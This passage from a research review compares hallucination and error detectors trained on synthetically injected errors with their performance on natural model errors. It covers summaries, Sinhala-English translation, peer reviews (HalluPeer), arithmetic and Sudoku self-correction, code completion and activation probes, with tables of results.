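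Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, came closest to testing this explanation. They trained three small models on worked multiplication problems with inserted mistakes, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They gave each model an unfinished solution that ended in an error and checked whether it recognised the error. The one-billion-parameter Gemma-3 recognised 83% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones.

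The injected errors differed from the natural ones in where they occurred, not in kind. For 99% of the natural errors in a sample, the injector produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 attempts. But the natural errors came from a copy of the same model trained without mistakes, so they fell on the calculations that this model tends to get wrong. If the detector repeats such a calculation, it may get the same wrong answer and miss the error.

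Another model, Qwen2.5-Math, did better, recognising 100% of the injected errors and 78% of the natural ones. But it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the injected ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the wrong step.

Each model in this experiment checked the errors of a near copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro have the same weak points. Researchers could test the explanation with images by first asking the detector directly about each detail, such as which icons are on the screen. If the explanation is right, the detector should miss natural errors mainly in the details it also gets wrong when asked directly.

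Wang and colleagues offer the last explanation in the table, that an injected error is a small change to clean text, while a natural error is entangled with the process that produced the whole description. Someone could test this with their data by copying each natural error on its own into the corrected description and checking whether models then find it more easily.

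## Do detectors trained on injected errors work on natural ones?

Detectors trained on injected errors sometimes work on natural ones. The FAVA model was trained only on injected errors, but it beat prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 at detecting natural errors in chatbot output. Other detectors gained little from such training, and one small model that recognised 94% of injected errors recognised only 8% of the natural errors made by a near copy of itself. Success depends largely on what the detector can check the text against and how closely the injected errors resemble natural ones.

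### Early doubts about summaries

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compares news-summary detectors trained on two kinds of artificial error with detectors trained on human-labelled errors.

For the first kind, they followed FactCC's rules, which swap names, numbers and pronouns or add "not". In a summary about a gold pendant found in a Norfolk field, for example, a swap changes the location to Ohio. They used 50,000 examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles and a similar number from BBC articles.

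The second kind is closer to elicited errors. Goyal and Durrett had a paraphrasing model rewrite each correct summary and rank the results, then kept the tenth-best. They assumed a low-ranked paraphrase is more likely to contain mistakes, and labelled any new information in it as false. This gave them 40,000 examples for each news source.

They then read real model-written summaries and classified the errors. In 100 summaries of BBC articles, 60% of the errors added new material. Only 14% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries contained an error, and most of those garbled an event from the article. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

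Models make that kind of mistake when they shorten or merge sentences. FactCC's rules produce event errors almost entirely by swapping pronouns, so the resulting training data contains very few examples like the one about the boys.

Detectors trained on artificial errors did poorly on real summaries, and those trained on human labels of individual words did better. However, detectors trained on human-labelled errors in BBC summaries did not transfer to CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so training on natural errors may not be enough if they come from a different kind of text.

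The rules were not useless, though. In Kryściński and colleagues' own test, they had worked far better than existing inference and fact-checking data.

### Early doubts about translation

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins raised a similar objection for machine translation in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2023). As Obeysekara and Jayatilleke recount in *Fact over Fiction* (2026), they argued that artificial errors differ fundamentally from translation systems' hallucinations, in which the output may repeat itself or depart partly or wholly from the source. They also found that the probability the translating model gave its own output, a very simple signal, often worked about as well as complex metrics that need a reference translation.

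Obeysekara and Jayatilleke nevertheless trained a detector on injected errors, because nobody had labelled natural ones for translation from Sinhala to English. They altered correct English translations in five ways, such as replacing a name, changing a number, or swapping the subject and object of a verb. On injected test errors, their detector had an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for using the translation model's confidence to detect errors.

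That lead may not hold for natural errors. In this test, the confidence score measured the probability that a translation model assigned to a sentence somebody else had altered. In practice, the score would have to work on sentences the model had generated itself.

Since all the alterations were to the English text, the detector might also have learned to recognise tampered English. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tested this by changing or removing the Sinhala source:

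| Condition | F1 on word pieces | AUC on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct source | 0.841 | 0.970 |
| Source of a different sentence | 0.314 | 0.540 |
| No source | 0.295 | 0.507 |
| A new detector, trained and tested without sources | 0.622 | 0.850 |

The first three rows show that the detector depends on the source. The last row shows that many of the injected errors can be detected from the English alone, so a high score on this test set partly reflects how well the detector spots construction artefacts.

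When Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran the detector on 1,485 sentences translated by each of eight systems, it flagged between 51 and 433 sentences per system. Nobody has checked these flags. Some are probably false alarms on synonyms, because the training data sometimes labels a harmless change such as "said" to "stated" as an error. They say they have not verified transfer to natural errors.

### How HalluPeer fits errors to sentences

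HalluPeer is one of the few projects with tests on both unfamiliar injectors and natural errors. Lin and colleagues collected 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and inserted errors in six steps:

1. A model keeps only reviews that agree with the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer sums up the discussion of a paper.
2. Another model tags each sentence by topic, such as novelty, evaluation or clarity.
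3. A screening step rules out broad error categories that cannot apply. A number error, for instance, needs a sentence with a number in it.
4. The pipeline pairs the sentence with the detailed instructions in the remaining categories, and a model rejects pairs that would look unnatural.
5. The injector rewrites the sentence according to one instruction, such as replacing the year of a citation.
6. A model compares the new sentence with the old one and discards it if they mean the same.

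This leaves about ten possible errors per sentence. Steps 3 and 4 matter for transfer to natural errors, because a wrong number in a remark about clear writing would be easy to spot without reading the paper.

However, steps 1 and 6 never compare the review with the paper itself, so an altered complaint may still be correct. The same model, Qwen3-32B, also did all the work in steps 1, 4, 5 and 6, so its checks may have missed its own mistakes.

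### Errors from unfamiliar injectors

Lin and colleagues trained a detector, also based on Qwen3-32B, on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted. They then had two other models insert and verify the test errors, using the same taxonomy and procedure. These are the F1 scores for whole reviews, as percentages:

| Injector of the test errors | NeurIPS | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as in training | 89.8 | 89.1 |
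| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 |

No score moved by more than two points, except scores for finding the exact span, which fell by up to 4.5 points on Mistral's errors.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector doesn't merely exploit superficial traces in the wording. The test rules out heavy reliance on traces peculiar to Qwen3-32B, but not on traces that all three injectors share. An obvious candidate is the change of style in each altered review between the sentences a language model rewrote and the reviewer's own prose. A detector that recognised this change would do well whichever model had rewritten the sentences. Having a model reword some correct sentences in the unaltered reviews would test for this.

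### What the authentic reviews show

The 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews are a better test because they contain no inserted errors. Experts labelled them without seeing any detector's output, and the detector had trained only on altered ICLR reviews. The detector flagged all 20 reviews that contained a hallucination, but also 252 others, so its precision was 7%.

Lin and colleagues found a similar figure when they ran a detector on 13,803 reviews. They inspected 200 of its flags and confirmed 11, or 5.5%. In one confirmed case, the reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2. Some false alarms came from reviewers who repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

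The perfect recall comes from only 20 errors, so the true recall could be as low as about 83%. A flag on a review also doesn't show that the detector found the error in it. With a false-alarm rate of 22%, the detector would have flagged about four of the 20 reviews even if it couldn't recognise any of their errors. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, also flagged all 20 without training on HalluPeer.

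To see what the training added, one has to compare the detector with the same model before training. The table includes balanced accuracy, which gives faulty and correct reviews equal weight:

| Detector | Altered NeurIPS reviews | Real reviews: recall | Real reviews: false alarms | Real reviews: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 63% | 95% | 29.5% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on altered ICLR reviews | 86% | 100% | 22.1% | 89% |
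| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 56% | 100% | 33.0% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | not tested | 85% | 0.3% | 92% |

Training raised accuracy by 23 points on altered reviews but by only six on real ones. Of those six points, 2.5 came from detecting one more hallucination, which could easily be luck. The drop in false alarms from 337 to 252 is too large to be luck, so training did help on natural text. It helped far less than the test on injected errors would suggest, partly because the untrained model was already much better on real reviews than on altered ones.

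The trained detector is somewhat useful as a first filter. Someone who read only the 272 reviews it flagged would do 23% of the reading and find every known hallucination. With Claude's flags, they would read only 20 reviews but miss three hallucinations.

### Why matching the errors may not be enough

If detectors trained on injected errors fail on natural ones because the two look different, a better injector should solve the problem. Wu and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment that aimed to teach models to correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning, which takes much more computing power.

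Besides multiplication, the three small models learned to fill in 4 × 4 Sudoku grids. A fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four wrong steps. Training skipped these steps so that the models would learn to point out and correct errors but not to make them.

The researchers based the multiplication errors on mistakes that trained models had made, such as forgetting to carry a digit. For each of the three models, the injector could exactly reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors. For 70% of Qwen2.5-Math's errors, more than 15% of the injector's attempts would have been identical to the model's error.

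The training raised the models' accuracy in multiplication by less than five points. In Sudoku, accuracy rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. Recognition was high on injected errors but fell sharply on natural ones in every case except Qwen2.5-Math's multiplication.

A simple rule could produce this result. Suppose the model learns to flag any step that differs from the one it would have written:

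| Error | Step in the solution | Step the model would write | Does the rule flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected at random | wrong | usually right | usually yes |
| Made by the same model | wrong | the same wrong step | no |

If the model gets 95% of steps right, this rule catches roughly 95% of randomly placed errors and almost none of the model's own. So making injected errors resemble the model's own is not enough if the injector puts them in steps the model rarely gets wrong.

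Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and the rule can't fully explain the results, because Qwen2.5-Math still recognised most of the natural multiplication errors. The Sudoku result is harder to explain this way. Checking a move for a clash only requires looking at the row, column and block, yet Qwen2.5-Math's recognition fell from 94% to 8%. But the researchers measured how well injected errors matched natural ones only for multiplication, so their injected Sudoku errors may not have resembled natural ones.

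A result about correction applies directly to detectors only where it concerns recognising errors, since that is detection. Correcting an error is a further step that can fail on its own, as it often did for Qwen2.5-Math.

The models also had no reference documents. A detector like FAVA reads documents that should contain the right answer, so it doesn't need to have learned the answer in training. The result is most worrying for detectors that rely on what they learned in training, especially when they check text by the same model or a closely related one. Even for those detectors, the evidence comes from very small models and two toy tasks.

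In early trials, Wu and colleagues prompted language models to insert errors, but the output often either included an admission of the error or contained an implausible one.

### Code completion: gains from which data?

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements on both artificial and real tests, but its models were trained to complete code, not to detect errors. These models fill a gap in code using the code before and after it. They hallucinate if, for example, they call a function that doesn't exist.

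They took about 400,000 gaps from public code and had three OpenAI models write plausible but wrong completions of four types. From the resulting 2.5 million examples, they selected 100,000 to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table shows how often the model then reproduced the developer's code exactly:

| Training | Delulu | Real-FIM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 0.2% |
| Correct completions only | 61.7% | 4.2% |
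| Correct and wrong completions, with the ORPO method | 62.4% | 3.7% |
| Correct and wrong completions, with the DPO method | 24.2% | 1.7% |

Delulu is a benchmark built around the same four error types, while Real-FIM-Eval consists of code that developers added to real projects. The second row is the main result, and that model was trained only on what the developers had written, not directly on the injected errors. ORPO and DPO train a model to prefer the correct completion to the wrong one. Adding the injected errors with ORPO changed the scores by less than a point, while adding them with DPO made the model much worse on Delulu.

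The injected errors could still help select useful training examples. Erfanian and colleagues showed the errors to three other models and counted how many accepted each as correct. A model trained on 5,000 gaps with hard-to-spot errors scored 37.7% on Delulu, compared with 32.7% for one trained on gaps with obvious errors. But both scored below the untrained model's 42.9%, and with about 16,600 gaps per group, the difference between the two trained models shrank to less than a point.

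Part of the main gain came from learning when to stop, which is unrelated to hallucination. The untrained model often kept writing after it had filled the gap. Cutting its answers to the right number of lines raises its Delulu score to 48.8%, which accounts for about six of the 19 points gained.

A completion can be correct without matching the developer's code, so the low score on real edits doesn't mean that 96% of the completions were hallucinations. Many of these edits are also longer than the single names and arguments that the training concentrated on. The study shows that training on selected real code helps a small model somewhat beyond the benchmark the training was designed for. It provides little evidence about whether injected errors make good training data for a detector.

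### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Injected errors usually appear in text that another model wrote. This could be a problem for detectors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, because the signs of an error might appear only in the activations of the model that made it.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether each token belongs to a hallucinated name, date, citation or similar item. Five open models wrote long answers to prompts that asked for many specific details, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the details with web search.

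For Llama 3.3 70B, the probes had an AUC of 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also lightly adjusted the model. When the better version wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items, it caught about 70% of the hallucinated ones.

They then gave each model text written by the other four. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own text. Changing the source of the training data made equally little difference. A probe on Mistral Small did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as when trained on Mistral Small's own.

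The kind of text mattered more. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

So a detector can recognise errors in text it didn't write. That removes one objection to injected errors, but not the one from Wu and colleagues' experiment. Models made all the errors here themselves, and different models may well go wrong on the same obscure facts, whereas an injector can change a fact that every model knows.

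Obeso and colleagues used injected errors only to check their labels. They altered facts in reworded Wikipedia passages and had Claude label them. Claude found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If natural errors are harder to find, the labels on the models' answers miss more than 19.4% of them. The experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on injected errors works on natural ones. Training one probe on each kind and testing both on natural errors with careful human labels would answer that.

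### When injected training data is worth using

The strongest argument for training on injected errors is that natural ones take so much reading to find. Lin and colleagues' experts read 58 reviews for each hallucination they found, so collecting 1,000 natural examples would take about 58,000 reviews, more than the whole HalluPeer collection. Injection also supplies rare types of error that natural data lacks. And the same model usually improves with this training. On real reviews, for example, it raises fewer false alarms.

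But as models have improved, prompting one has become a more attractive alternative to training a detector. On the real reviews, a prompted Claude Opus 4.7 was far more precise than the trained 32-billion-parameter detector. Training on natural errors can also work better than training on injected ones. Huang and Lane found that a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth's natural errors beat the FAVA model on FavaBench, although the RAGTruth-trained model was almost twice as large. Injected training data makes most sense for a small, cheap detector that must read a lot of text in a field where nobody has labelled natural errors.

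The studies differ too much in models, tasks and scoring for a strict comparison, but they do suggest some conditions for success:

| Training on injected errors | What the detector could consult | Result on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FAVA model | Retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs | Better than ChatGPT with the same kind of search |
| Chang and colleagues' classifier | The arguments it had to summarise faithfully | AUC of 0.953 |
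| Lin and colleagues' detector | The reviewed paper | Six points better than without training |
| Goyal and Durrett's detectors | The news article | Poor |
| Wu and colleagues' models | Nothing | Usually a collapse in recognition |

The detectors that transferred to natural errors had a source to check against. Goyal and Durrett's detector also had a source but didn't transfer, so having a source isn't enough. Their injected errors were mostly swaps that real summarisation models seldom make, whereas Mishra and colleagues chose FAVA's error types to match the mistakes chatbots make. Chang and colleagues avoided unnatural wording by changing only the input.

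The detector's threshold also needs adjusting for natural text. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that thresholds tuned on balanced artificial data flag too much real output. Correct natural text is enough to measure false alarms, and most natural text is correct, so this adjustment doesn't require many natural errors. If Lin and colleagues raised their threshold until it flagged only 5% of the clean reviews, there would be 57 false alarms instead of 252. If the detector still caught 16 of the 20 hallucinations, its precision would rise from 7% to 22%. Natural errors would be needed only to measure how many the detector catches, and 20 are too few to measure that well.
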